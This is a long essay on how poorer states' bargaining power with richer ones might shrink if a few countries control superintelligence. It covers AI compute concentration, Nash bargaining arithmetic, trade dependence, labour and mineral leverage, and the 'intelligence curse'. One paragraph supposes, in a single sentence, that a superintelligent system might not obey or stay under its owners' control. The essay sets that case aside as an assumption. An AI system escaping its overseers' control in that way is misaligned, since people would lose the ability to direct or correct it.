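# Poorer states' bargaining power if a few nations control superintelligence

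## Bargaining power between states and who controls advanced AI

Poorer countries supply richer ones with labour and minerals, buy their exports, vote in the United Nations, and in some cases host their military bases. In return, richer countries offer wages, prices, aid, trade terms and sometimes restraint. If a handful of countries come to own machines that do nearly all mental work better than people do, it is unclear whether this exchange would continue, because poorer countries might have nothing left to withhold that the owners would miss. They might then depend on the owners permanently.

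A milder version of the problem already exists. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. The chapter *AI’s Political Impact* in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* opens with a hypothetical minister in a developing country who is considering two proposals. She can buy chips, models and cloud services from the leading AI economies, which gets her the technology quickly but leaves her reliant on foreign suppliers. Or her country can build its own, which it may well be unable to afford. If the technology were superintelligence rather than today's AI, buying it would be far more valuable to her, and building it would be even harder.

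### Who the parties are

Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research, strategy and engineering. The controlling powers are the few states that would own and direct it, together with the firms under their jurisdiction. Grouping firms with states obscures some real conflicts between them, but a poorer country that wants access must deal with both at once, because the firm sets the price and the state can forbid the sale.

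Poorer states are low- and middle-income countries without a frontier AI developer (a company that trains models at the leading edge). China is excluded, whatever its income per head, because it has several such companies. India is included, though it fits awkwardly. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, point out that India can use its domestic market and public digital systems to make itself heard, while Fiji or a Caribbean island has to rely on templates from UNESCO or a regional body. An argument that holds for Fiji may well fail for India, so India needs separate treatment wherever size matters.

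Middle powers are richer or larger countries without their own frontier AI, such as Germany, Japan or South Korea. The rich Gulf states are also middle powers, although people often group them with the Global South. Several middle powers make things that the controlling powers cannot, for now, get anywhere else. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, the World Bank notes, and two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, are major suppliers of memory chips. Taiwan, whose statehood is disputed, is in a similar economic position. Its chipmaker TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

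Most poorer states are at the raw-materials end of that supply chain. The Democratic Republic of Congo mined 52% of the world's tantalum in 2025, a metal used in the capacitors inside advanced chips. But *AI's Political Impact* argues that mining a material rarely gives a country bargaining power unless it can also process it, and most developing countries cannot. Middle powers also have money, which lets them hold out longer in a dispute.

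Everything up to the question of a ban assumes that the system does what its owners tell it to do and that they stay in charge of it. Many researchers doubt this. If they are right, the owners would have no more say over the future than anyone else, and the terms on which Ghana can license the system would be a minor concern. The assumption isolates the separate problem of who owns the technology if it works as its owners intend.

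### How concentrated AI is in 2026

The best available guide to which nations would control superintelligence is who holds the inputs to AI now. The most telling input is computing power, because developers need enormous amounts of it both to train a leading model and to run it for many users. *Geopolitics of AI*, an ongoing data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that 72% of the AI computing power the world has acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18% or so.

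The American share is still growing. It reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data reported in 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. A simple count of chips would give China 18%, but many of those chips are weak, partly because of export controls. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a different method and got a similar result, finding that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of large computing clusters and China had 15%. Epoch AI, using the same kind of data, noted that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles. Middle powers therefore have little AI capacity of their own to bargain with.

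Poorer states have very little AI computing capacity. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's total, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), and only 32 countries host any data centre specialised for AI. About 75% of the 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025 was in the United States.

All these figures describe where chips are, but the host country doesn't necessarily control them, since an American firm can own a data centre in Nairobi. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A poorer state that hosts a foreign-owned data centre gets some jobs, some tax revenue and a heavier load on its power grid. Whether it also gets leverage depends on how easily the owner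 could serve the same customers from somewhere else.

Counts of data centres are more popular than measures of computing power but less useful. Stanford HAI gives the United States 5,427, more than ten times any other country. Cai and Guan use a different directory, which lists 4,438 for the United States, around 500 each for Germany and the United Kingdom, 369 for China and about 260 for all of Africa. The two sources differ by nearly a thousand on the American total. The bigger problem is that a count treats a modest server hall in Lagos the same as a campus that draws as much power as a city, so Africa's 260 make the continent look better off than it is. Size is a better guide than number. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States dominates the list of the sixty largest AI data centres operating or under construction, and that three of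 them are in China.

Model production is more evenly split, at least between the top two countries. American institutions contributed to 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions to 30 and South Korean institutions to 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Stanford HAI takes these figures from a list curated by Epoch's staff, who choose models for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so a useful local-language model from Kenya could easily be left out. The list is still an adequate measure of who is near the frontier. Companies produced more than 90% of the models, and OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Alibaba account for 42 of them.

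Investment is even more concentrated. Of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2025, $285.9 billion (83%) went to the United States, $12.4 billion to China and $5.9 billion to the United Kingdom, according to Stanford figures cited by Cai and Guan. California alone received $218 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). These figures leave out state money, which matters a good deal in China, so the 23-to-1 ratio between the United States and China overstates the gap in their total spending. Leaving out state money does not, however, exaggerate either country's lead over Bangladesh. The five big American firms plan to spend more than $750 billion on capital projects in 2026, which the World Bank puts at more than Argentina's yearly output and well over one and a half times that of Bangladesh.

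Other states' bargaining power depends heavily on whether China remains a second controlling power, because a buyer with two sellers is in a much better position than a buyer with one. China looks close to the United States in model performance but much weaker in hardware. In March 2026 the best American model led by just 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), and a year earlier the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had briefly drawn level. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is also that smugglers had brought in about a third of China's total AI computing power by the end of 2025. There may be only one seller if superintelligence depends mostly on computing power, but two or more if clever methods matter more.

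Stanford's figures show world AI computing capacity growing by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, so a country that bought chips and then stopped would hold less than a third of its original share a year later. Growth may have slowed a little since then. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly chip sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Even at that rate, a poorer state would have to more than double its purchases every year to keep its share.

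Because a few firms spend billions developing advanced AI, other countries can adapt the finished models without spending billions themselves, a benefit the World Bank stresses in its main messages. The same concentration also makes those countries dependent on the firms.

### What a refusal is worth

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party because that party would lose something without a deal. Leverage is a particular asset or action that gives a state this ability, such as a mineral, a workforce or a vote. A party's outside option is what it ends up with if there is no deal. Some consequences of these ideas are counterintuitive, and they come up often in the debate about AI and poorer countries.

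The mathematician John Nash gave the standard account in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two parties can produce something worth V between them. If they fail to agree, they fall back on outside options, d₁ for one and d₂ for the other. Nash set tactics aside and wrote down what any reasonable settlement should satisfy. The parties leave nothing on the table. If their positions are identical, they get the same. Changing the units in which either side's satisfaction is measured changes nothing, and neither does removing a possible deal that they would not have picked anyway. Only one rule meets all of these conditions. The parties choose the shares x₁ and x₂ that make the product of their gains over their outside options as large as possible:

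(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂), where x₁ + x₂ = V

Suppose that an extra unit of money is worth the same to each side however much it already has. Call the surplus S = V − d₁ − d₂. If one party takes t of it and the other takes S − t, the product t(S − t) peaks at t = S/2. So each party gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

x₁ = d₁ + (V − d₁ − d₂) / 2

Suppose a poorer state and a state that controls superintelligence can make a deal worth 100 in total. The poorer state would supply workers and ore, and the controlling state would supply capital and a market. Without the deal, the poorer state gets 20 and the controlling state gets 30, so the deal creates a surplus of 50. If they split the surplus equally, the poorer state ends up with 45 and the controlling state with 55.

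Automation then lets the power do at home most of what it used to buy, which raises its outside option from 30 to 70. The deal is still worth 100, so the surplus shrinks to 10, and the poorer state now gets 25 while the power gets 75. The poorer state has lost nearly half its income from the deal, even though its workers are as good and its ore as rich as before, because the power can now do better without them.

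That pessimistic case leaves out growth. Superintelligence should make many things cheaper and better, such as medicine, and some of that benefit would reach the poorer state through trade. Suppose the deal grows to 300 and the power's outside option to 220. The surplus is then 60, and the poorer state gets 50 while the power gets 250. The poorer state is now richer than it was at the start, but if it refused the deal, the power would lose only 30 out of 250, or 12%, compared with 25 out of 55, or 45%, at the start.

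| | Deal worth | Outside options (poorer state, power) | Split (poorer state, power) | Loss to poorer state if no deal | Loss to power if no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 20, 30 | 45, 55 | 56% | 45% |
| Automation | 100 | 20, 70 | 25, 75 | 20% | 7% |
| Automation and growth | 300 | 20, 220 | 50, 250 | 60% | 12% |
| The same, with a rival seller | 300 | 60, 220 | 70, 230 | 14% | 4% |

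In the last row, another controlling power offers the poorer state a deal that would leave it with 60. This triples the poorer state's outside option and raises its share of the original deal from 50 to 70. The first power needs the poorer state even less than before, since it would now lose only 10 out of 230 if talks broke down, but the poorer state still does better because it can take the other offer. This is why China's uncertain position as a second seller matters so much, and why a quiet agreement between two sellers to stop competing would mean much worse terms for everyone who buys from them.

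One objection to reading much into the percentages is that the poorer state's threat has grown when measured in money. A refusal costs the power 30 in the third row, compared with 25 in the first.

One reason is that the side that can wait longer usually gets more in real negotiations, and a state that gives up 12% of its payoff can wait much longer than one that gives up 60%. The other reason, which the simple formula ignores, is that money matters less to those who have a lot of it. Suppose each side cares about proportional gains, so that going from 20 to 40 means as much to the poorer state as going from 220 to 440 would mean to the power. Nash's rule still applies, with logarithms in place of the raw sums. The poorer state then gets about 44 in the first row and about 45 in the third, a gain of about one unit even though the deal has tripled in value.

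The objection still has some force. Negotiators for a mining company or a cloud provider focus on the 30 that their own business would lose rather than on their country's total income, and they lobby accordingly. Where a few firms inside the controlling power carry most of the loss, a threat that looks small to its government can still get results.

Economists also disagree about how outside options should affect the split. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that an outside option should count only if it beats what the party would get by continuing to bargain. If the two sides would otherwise split the deal evenly, outside options of 20 and 30 have no effect, and each side gets 50 in the first row. An outside option of 70 does count, so the power takes 70 and leaves 30. In the third row the power takes 220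 and leaves 80. The poorer state gets more than the 50 it would get under Nash's solution, but the power no longer cares whether the deal happens. The amounts vary by model, but in all of them automation alone makes the poorer state poorer, growth can make it richer again, and its refusal counts for proportionally less than it used to.

The main empirical question is how much superintelligence would improve the controlling state's alternatives to dealing with poorer states. To improve them, it would have to replace what poorer states now sell or make it unnecessary. That could happen quickly for call centres and slowly for cobalt, and a machine may not be able to replace votes in the United Nations.

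### Dependence and chokepoints

The example takes the outside options as given. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how a strong state might shape those options to its advantage, using Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s as his case. By the end of the decade, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Either government could stop the trade, but doing so would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

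This is asymmetric dependence, meaning that one side would lose much more than the other if the relation ended. Hirschman argued that it grows out of trade that benefits both sides. Germany paid good prices for Bulgarian crops, and the better the terms, the more Bulgaria had to lose. The third row of the table shows the same pattern. The poorer state is richer than at the start, which is true in only one other row, but a breakdown would cost it 60% of its income, the largest share in any row.

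*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive to a cut-off if it hurts straight away, and vulnerable if it still hurts after the country has had time to adjust. Only vulnerability gives the supplier lasting power. For example, two countries may import the same share of their oil and suffer equally in the first month of an embargo, but if one of them can reopen its own wells, only the other is vulnerable.

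An American AI supplier's hold over another country depends mainly on how well that country's ministries would manage a year after losing the supplier's model. The share of ministries using the model is a poor measure of this. The hold is weak if they could switch with little loss to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with enough computing power can run it, and strong if the best system is vastly more useful than the best open one. For many uses today, switching would lose little. That would be true of far fewer uses if the supplier had superintelligence and the open models were still about as capable as today's.

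Keohane and Nye also warned against predicting outcomes from the balance of dependence alone. Canada depended on the United States far more than the United States depended on Canada, yet it got its way in many of their disputes because it cared more about the particular issue and its government was less divided about it. Poorer states should keep some of this advantage in a world with superintelligence, but how much is hard to say, since a government with superhuman advisers may be less likely to lose through inattention.

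This kind of power often works without threats. *AI's Political Impact* gives the example of genetically modified crops. When governments had to decide around 2000 whether to join the Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety treaty favoured by the European Union, states with closer ties to the Union tended to ratify early, while states closer to the United States held back or stayed out. The chapter finds a similar pattern in Pax Silica, an American initiative of 2025 on AI supply chains. Its signatories, including India and the Philippines, tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade much more than the United States relies on them.

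This evidence is only suggestive. Countries with close ties also tend to want the same things, and the World Bank's team acknowledges that some signatories may have joined for the investment. But dependence can have an effect without an open threat, because a finance minister who can guess what Washington would dislike may never put it on the agenda.

Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries, while Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) is about networks. Financial messaging, internet and supply networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because users want to connect where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out. In 2012, after pressure from the United States and an order from the European Union, Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use for international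 payments. They then found it very hard to do business even with countries that had no quarrel with Iran.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. AI has several, including ASML's machines, which cost at least $220 million each, TSMC's factories and the large cloud providers. The models themselves may be another, and the 2026 restrictions on foreign access to frontier models made that possibility less theoretical. A country can avoid this last chokepoint by using open-weight models, but it still faces the others. *AI's Political Impact* observes that running these models at scale requires either data centres full of chips that the major powers control or an account with a cloud provider, which is often based in one of those powers.

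Farrell and Newman's insistence on legal authority matters because a state can hold a chokepoint without being free to use it. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, has kept those machines from China. Dutch leverage is enormous and widely recognized, but a stronger ally has a large say in how the Dutch use it. Middle powers have more to bargain with than poorer states do, but less than their place in the supply chain would suggest.

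### Poor, dependent, or without leverage

Writers on the subject tend to treat poverty, dependence and lack of leverage as one problem. A country is poor if its people have little. It is dependent if it would lose a great deal when its relationship with another state or firm ended. It lacks leverage if others would lose little when it refused to deal with them. These conditions often occur together, so they are commonly confused, but they need different remedies. Aid can relieve poverty while leaving a country more dependent than before, and a second supplier reduces dependence but may not increase leverage.

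North Korea's people are among the poorest in Asia, and China accounts for most of its trade. Yet it has repeatedly extracted aid and concessions from much stronger states, including China. It has nuclear weapons, and its collapse would be a calamity for its neighbours. Nobody should want to copy North Korea, but it shows that a poor and dependent state can still have leverage if others cannot ignore what it might do or what might happen to it.

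Albania in the 1980s depended very little on other states but had almost no leverage over them. Its 1976 constitution banned foreign loans, and after it broke with China in 1978 it had no patron. Other states could do little to Albania by cutting it off, because it had largely cut itself off already, and they would have lost little if it had refused them anything. It was also the poorest country in Europe. A poorer state that turned down superintelligence altogether to stay independent would be making a similar choice, and its citizens would be worse off every year as a result.

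International relations scholars have long argued about which of these a government should mind most. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) held that states with no world government over them have to ask who gains more from a deal, not just whether both gain. On that view, the move from 45 and 55 to 50 and 250 is a loss for the poorer state. This looks perverse for a country where children die of malaria. Five extra units may fund a vaccination programme, and nobody in the villages is worse off because California got richer.

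Robert Powell answered in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that the gap matters when the side that gains more can later use its advantage against the other. Where using force would do a state more harm than good, states can focus on their own gains alone. Powell wrote about war, but the test also works for other kinds of pressure. The poorer state should accept its 50 if the power with 250 can only enjoy its lead. But if that power can use its lead to rewrite the next deal, the poorer state can't count on getting 50 again.

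Monaco shows that depending on a stronger state can leave even a rich country with little bargaining power. It has one of the highest incomes per head in the world, and France is responsible for its defence and surrounds it by land. This arrangement has been very comfortable for most of the past century. But in 1962 Charles de Gaulle wanted to stop French citizens from moving there to avoid tax, and France put customs posts on the border. Monaco had no way to retaliate, and in 1963 it signed a convention that let France tax many of the French citizens who had settled there.

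By most standards that was a mild demand from a friendly democracy restrained by law and custom, and Monaco stayed rich. A poorer state in the third row of the table would be in something like Monaco's position, with much less money. It would be better off than before, but it would have a lot to lose and little it could threaten the stronger state with. How bad that is depends on what the stronger state comes to want, and on whether the poorer state can find another partner before then.

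## Labour as a source of leverage

A country's workers give its government leverage over foreigners who would lose something if those workers stopped working for them. Foreign firms open factories and call centres where wages are low. Rich countries rely on migrants to build houses and look after old people, and AI developers pay people in Nairobi or Caracas to label training data. A government can threaten to disrupt this work by setting minimum terms for employers or by stopping its citizens from taking the jobs.

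In February 2018, the Philippines barred its citizens from taking new jobs in Kuwait after a Filipina maid was found dead in a freezer there. About 250,000 Filipinos already worked in the country, many of them in private homes. In May, Kuwait signed an agreement that let domestic workers keep their passports and phones, and the Philippines lifted the ban.

Whether workers can organise is a separate question from whether their state has leverage, though writers on AI and labour often confuse the two. A strong union can raise wages in a country that foreigners barely depend on. A government can also win terms for workers who have no union, such as maids, who can hardly organise a strike because they live in separate households.

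The leverage is weaker when employers can hire elsewhere. In 2011, after Indonesia and the Philippines demanded better conditions for their maids in Saudi Arabia, the Saudi government stopped issuing visas to maids from both countries and looked to other countries for workers. It did not reach an agreement with the Philippines until the following year.

Remittances, the money that migrants send home, mostly give leverage to the host country. They have exceeded a third of Tajikistan's national income in recent years, and Russia, where most Tajik migrants work, could do without the workers far more easily than Tajikistan could do without the money. When Yemen declined to back the coalition against Iraq in 1990, Saudi Arabia withdrew the residence privileges of Yemeni workers, and some 800,000 of them had to go home.

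AI firms cannot easily do without data labellers. More than 50,000 people labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, the collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in machine vision. But *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) found little bargaining power among the data workers it studied in France, Madagascar and Venezuela between 2018 and 2022. AI firms buy the work through online platforms or small contractors, which compete with one another on price. Malagasy contractors with large orders could negotiate a little. Venezuelans, who had the fewest alternatives, earned between $0.50 and $1.50 for solving a thousand of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots.

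One platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly because it considered their work poor. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the poor quality to power cuts and old computers. Threatening to ban Venezuelans from working for the platform would have given their government no leverage, because the platform was already turning them away.

### The argument from substitution

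The case that superintelligence would end this kind of leverage has three steps:

1. Foreign firms and governments bargain for a poorer state's labour because they need it.
2. Superintelligence, together with capable robots, would give them a substitute.
3. They would then lose nothing if the state withheld its workers, so its leverage would be gone.

Foreigners bargain with poorer states because they need labour, but they rarely need the labour of one particular country. A clothing brand, for example, can move production from Bangladesh to Vietnam. Superintelligence would therefore destroy less leverage than one might expect from the number of workers, except where a country has something that others cannot quickly copy, such as India's huge supply of English-speaking engineers.

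Whether machines could replace these workers depends on what kind of work they do. The World Bank estimates that current generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. In its press release, the Bank calls these jobs "at risk" (World Bank, 2026). That is a stronger claim, because employers may keep people whose tasks a machine could do. The share is lower in poorer countries mainly because more people there farm, build or sell things in person. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that even in office jobs, workers in developing countries do much less of the non-routine analysis that generative AI is good at.

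Poorer states could lose much of their labour leverage even if few of their workers lose jobs, so they do not necessarily have three times as much time, or a third as much to lose. In low- and lower-middle-income countries nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Foreigners do not seek to hire most of them. Those they do hire are disproportionately in call centres, back offices and software, where generative AI is strongest. Outsourcing employs about 1.3 million Filipinos, according to the World Bank, or less than 3% of the country's workers. Losing those jobs would barely change the national employment figures, but would remove much of what American banks want from the Philippines.

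The evidence that AI is already displacing these workers is mixed. One large freelance platform reported that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, and employers in India posted fewer openings for the office jobs most exposed to AI. Other research reviewed by the World Bank finds no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggests that AI could increase it by making the workers more productive. Displacement could be quick if it comes, because the exposed workers tend to be online already, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported from the same research project.

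None of these figures is a forecast about superintelligence, which by definition could do nearly all office work. Manual work would still require robots, which would have to be built. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect robotics to lag behind AI and people to keep earning wages for manual work in the meantime. States that send builders and carers abroad might even gain leverage for some years, if the newly rich want bigger houses and more help at home. But laid-off office workers in rich countries would compete for the same jobs, and their governments would be under pressure to give them priority.

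The last step also needs a qualification, since people can matter to a foreign government even if it has no use for their work. In May 2021, Morocco was angry that Spain had admitted the leader of the Western Sahara independence movement to hospital. Moroccan border guards stood aside, and about 8,000 people crossed into the Spanish enclave of Ceuta in two days. Less than a year later, Spain endorsed Morocco's plan for Western Sahara. Superintelligence would not make such crossings more welcome, though it might make borders easier to police. Malawi also could not use this leverage, because it is far from any rich country's border.

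### When labour gets cheaper and when it stops mattering

Partial automation has a different effect from complete replacement. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, modelled a country that owns no capital and lives by exporting goods made with simple labour, such as textiles. Advanced economies combine this labour with their own, and with capital, to produce everything the world consumes. With K for capital and L for all labour, world output is

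Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

In a competitive market, each unit of labour earns what the last unit adds to output, which is (1 − α) × Y / L, where α is the share of output that goes to capital. This is also the country's terms of trade, meaning how much its exports will buy. Automation raises α. The price of labour rises because total output grows, but falls because labour gets a smaller share. The country ends up poorer in absolute terms if the world's capital per worker, K / L, is below e^(1/(1 − α)), because output then grows too little to make up for the smaller share.

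For example, suppose K / L is 3 and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per unit of labour rises from 1.55 to 1.73, making the world 12% richer, but the price of labour falls from 0.93 to 0.87, making the exporting country 7% poorer. If K / L is 10 instead, the same change makes the country about 5% richer. The units are arbitrary, so this example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for Bangladesh.

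A lower wage does not by itself reduce leverage. Suppose that poorer states supply 30% of the labour in the first example and all withhold it at once. The other countries lose about 1.5% of their income before automation and 1.6% after it. The threat is no weaker after automation because, in this model, machines still need people to work alongside them. But a single country with 1% of the labour could cost the others only about 0.001% of their income. Poorer states would have to act together to have meaningful leverage, and they have seldom done so with labour.

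Workers would no longer give a country leverage if machines could do whatever they do. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider this case, which is the closest to superintelligence with good robots. In the long run, the cost of the machines sets the wage, and the gains from further growth go to the owners of scarce natural resources. If a country withheld its workers, the buyer would just install more machines.

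The fall in income in the textile example is a short-run result. If capital and labour are the only inputs and interest rates return to their earlier level, investors build up capital until workers are better off than before. Scarce land or minerals can prevent this, because their owners may take the gains. The textile country is also unusually exposed because it makes nothing for itself, while real countries grow much of their own food and provide services such as haircuts locally.

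Korinek and Stiglitz worry more about countries than about workers in general. They argue in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* that domestic policy cannot make up for a loss that falls on a whole nation, because a government can tax winners at home to compensate the losers but cannot tax winners abroad.

### The intelligence curse

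Drago and Laine also make a political argument, starting within a single country. They claim that governments and firms look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax has good reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more.

Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a ruler who gets his money from oil needs only enough people to run the wells and the ports. He gains little by educating the rest, and they have little money with which to make demands.

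The intelligence curse is the same problem with AI in place of oil. Firms first stop hiring juniors, then replace their existing staff, starting with the lowest ranks. Tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies and their largest customers. Spending on schools and health no longer pays for itself, and people who have lost their jobs can no longer strike. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the original. Oil runs out, which gives an oil state some reason to prepare to need its people again, but AI keeps improving, so a state with superintelligence might never need them.

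The resource curse is a tendency with large exceptions, as Drago and Laine's own examples show. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Drago and Laine draw on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that such differences arise because rulers buy people off with welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway escaped the curse because it was a well-run democracy before it found oil.

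People generally have less leverage over a foreign government than over their own. The United States government doesn't live on Kenyan taxes or need Kenyan votes. It has only ever needed Kenyans for their goods and labour, and their government for its support, so they have less leverage to lose to superintelligence. The remedies are also weaker between states. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian because Norwegians, unlike people in Chad, can vote out a government that squanders it. Drago and Laine doubt that states would extend a basic income to non-citizens, and they expect less immigration once migrants no longer bring economic benefits. They fear a "global caste system based on country of birth".

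A poorer state would be better off in one respect than the argument suggests. If Kenya has no AI companies to tax, its government must still get its revenue from what Kenyans produce, so it has the usual reasons to keep them healthy and educated. The curse would apply only if the government came to depend on payments from abroad, such as aid or fees from foreign data centres.

Powerful states also sometimes help people they do not need. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme begun in 2003, has saved around 25 million lives by the US government's count, most of them in African countries that had very little to threaten Washington with. But in January 2025 a new administration froze foreign aid, clinics in several countries ran short of drugs, and the patients' governments could do little except ask for the aid to resume. In a world with superintelligence, such generosity would cost far less relative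 to income. Drago and Laine grant in *The Intelligence Curse* that abundance would reduce many harms, but they argue that people should still worry about an arrangement that leaves them without power. If they are right, the typical danger for a poorer state is neglect rather than exploitation.

### Why trade might continue anyway

Economists' standard reply to the claim that machines will make workers useless is the principle of comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still employ the secretary, because she loses an hour of surgery for every hour she types. Similarly, the owners of superintelligence should leave some work to people and put their machines to better use. The principle is correct, but it guarantees much less than people often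 think.

Suppose a robot can sew ten shirts an hour and a worker in Dhaka can sew one. While robots are scarce, each might be able to earn its owner $50 an hour doing something else, so every shirt it sews costs the owner $5 in lost earnings. The owner will therefore pay a person up to $5 to sew a shirt. Now suppose the owner can get unlimited robots for $1 an hour each, including the cost of building them. A robot-sewn shirt then costs ten cents, and the owner will pay a person at most that. If the owner and the worker agree on nine cents, both gain compared with no deal, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts, but the worker makes only 90 cents in a ten-hour day.

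The theory guarantees that a country does at least as well as it would without trade, but not that it does as well as it did before the robots arrived, or that wages will be enough to feed a worker. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who points out that people need a minimum income to survive and machines do not, so competition could push wages below that minimum.

The worker in Dhaka could turn down the 90 cents and go back to farming or driving a rickshaw, which is a serious objection to the bleakest forecasts. People in poorer countries can go on trading with one another however capable AI becomes, and this sets a floor under their incomes as long as they keep their land and can afford fuel and fertiliser. Barnett's worry about fixed inputs applies here, because a fast-growing machine economy might drive up the price of land and energy until local people could not afford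 them.

A floor under workers' incomes does not give them leverage. If the worker refuses to make shirts for nine cents each, the owner can have robots make them for ten, so she loses only one cent a shirt. A higher wage would make her loss even smaller, because it would be closer to what she would pay for the robots. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, the robots have raised her outside option until it is worth almost as much as the deal.

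### Cheap labour and human work

Low wages can delay automation. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) compares a garment worker earning $3 a day with an American earning $150. A machine that costs $100 a day would replace the American long before it replaced the garment worker. The delay could be long for sewing, because cloth is hard for robots to handle. It would be short for call centres, because software costs about the same to run whether it replaces a worker in Manila or Ohio.

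The delay also depends on robots staying expensive. A robot that cost $20,000, lasted ten years and worked three shifts a day would cost less than $2 a shift, before power and repairs. No robot at that price can yet do a garment worker's job, but superintelligence should be good at designing one.

If workers in Bangladesh keep their jobs only because they cost less than machines, the delay in automation gives their government little bargaining power. Threatening to withhold their labour would not secure higher wages, because higher wages would lead buyers to switch to machines. The government could demand other concessions, but only if labour still cost buyers less than machines once those were included.

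Some work may stay human because people prefer it or the law requires it. Many parents, for example, would want a person to teach their children however good the software was. Drago and Laine argue that this preference doesn't help if nobody has a reason to fund the school. Their objection is weak for rich democracies, where parents can vote for school funding, but stronger for a poorer state whose export earnings have collapsed.

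The leverage poorer states get from labour depends on which human workers customers want and on who writes the law. Importing countries make the rules for their own markets and tend to protect their own voters. In 2025, two American senators introduced a bill that would give callers the right to speak to a person located in the United States. It would protect some American call-centre jobs from AI, but it would not protect those in Manila.

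Migrants who work face to face have better prospects. A Filipina nurse might keep her job in a London hospital for decades if patients want a human at the bedside. But her government would have leverage over Britain only if hospitals could not find enough local people to replace nurses like her, and with so many other jobs gone, there would be no shortage of applicants.

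## Minerals, energy, data and markets as sources of leverage

Superintelligence might do the work of everyone in a Manila call centre, but it would still need metals for its chips, and land and power for its data centres. Its owners would also want customers, and perhaps data about places they know little about. Poorer states have all of these, but an asset gives them leverage only if somebody powerful needs it, can't quickly replace it and can't easily buy it from someone else.

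### Export bans on minerals

Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore is the most successful recent case. Indonesia imposed the ban in January 2014, relaxed it in 2017 and restored it in January 2020. It had the world's largest nickel reserves, and Chinese steelmakers needed the ore badly enough to build smelters in Indonesia. By the government's count, exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization and won in November 2022. Indonesia kept the ban and appealed to a tribunal that had no judges because the United States had blocked appointments.

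Indonesia got factories, jobs and more than half of the world market. But Chinese companies own most of the smelting capacity and brought the technology with them, so Indonesia moved up the supply chain by depending more on China.

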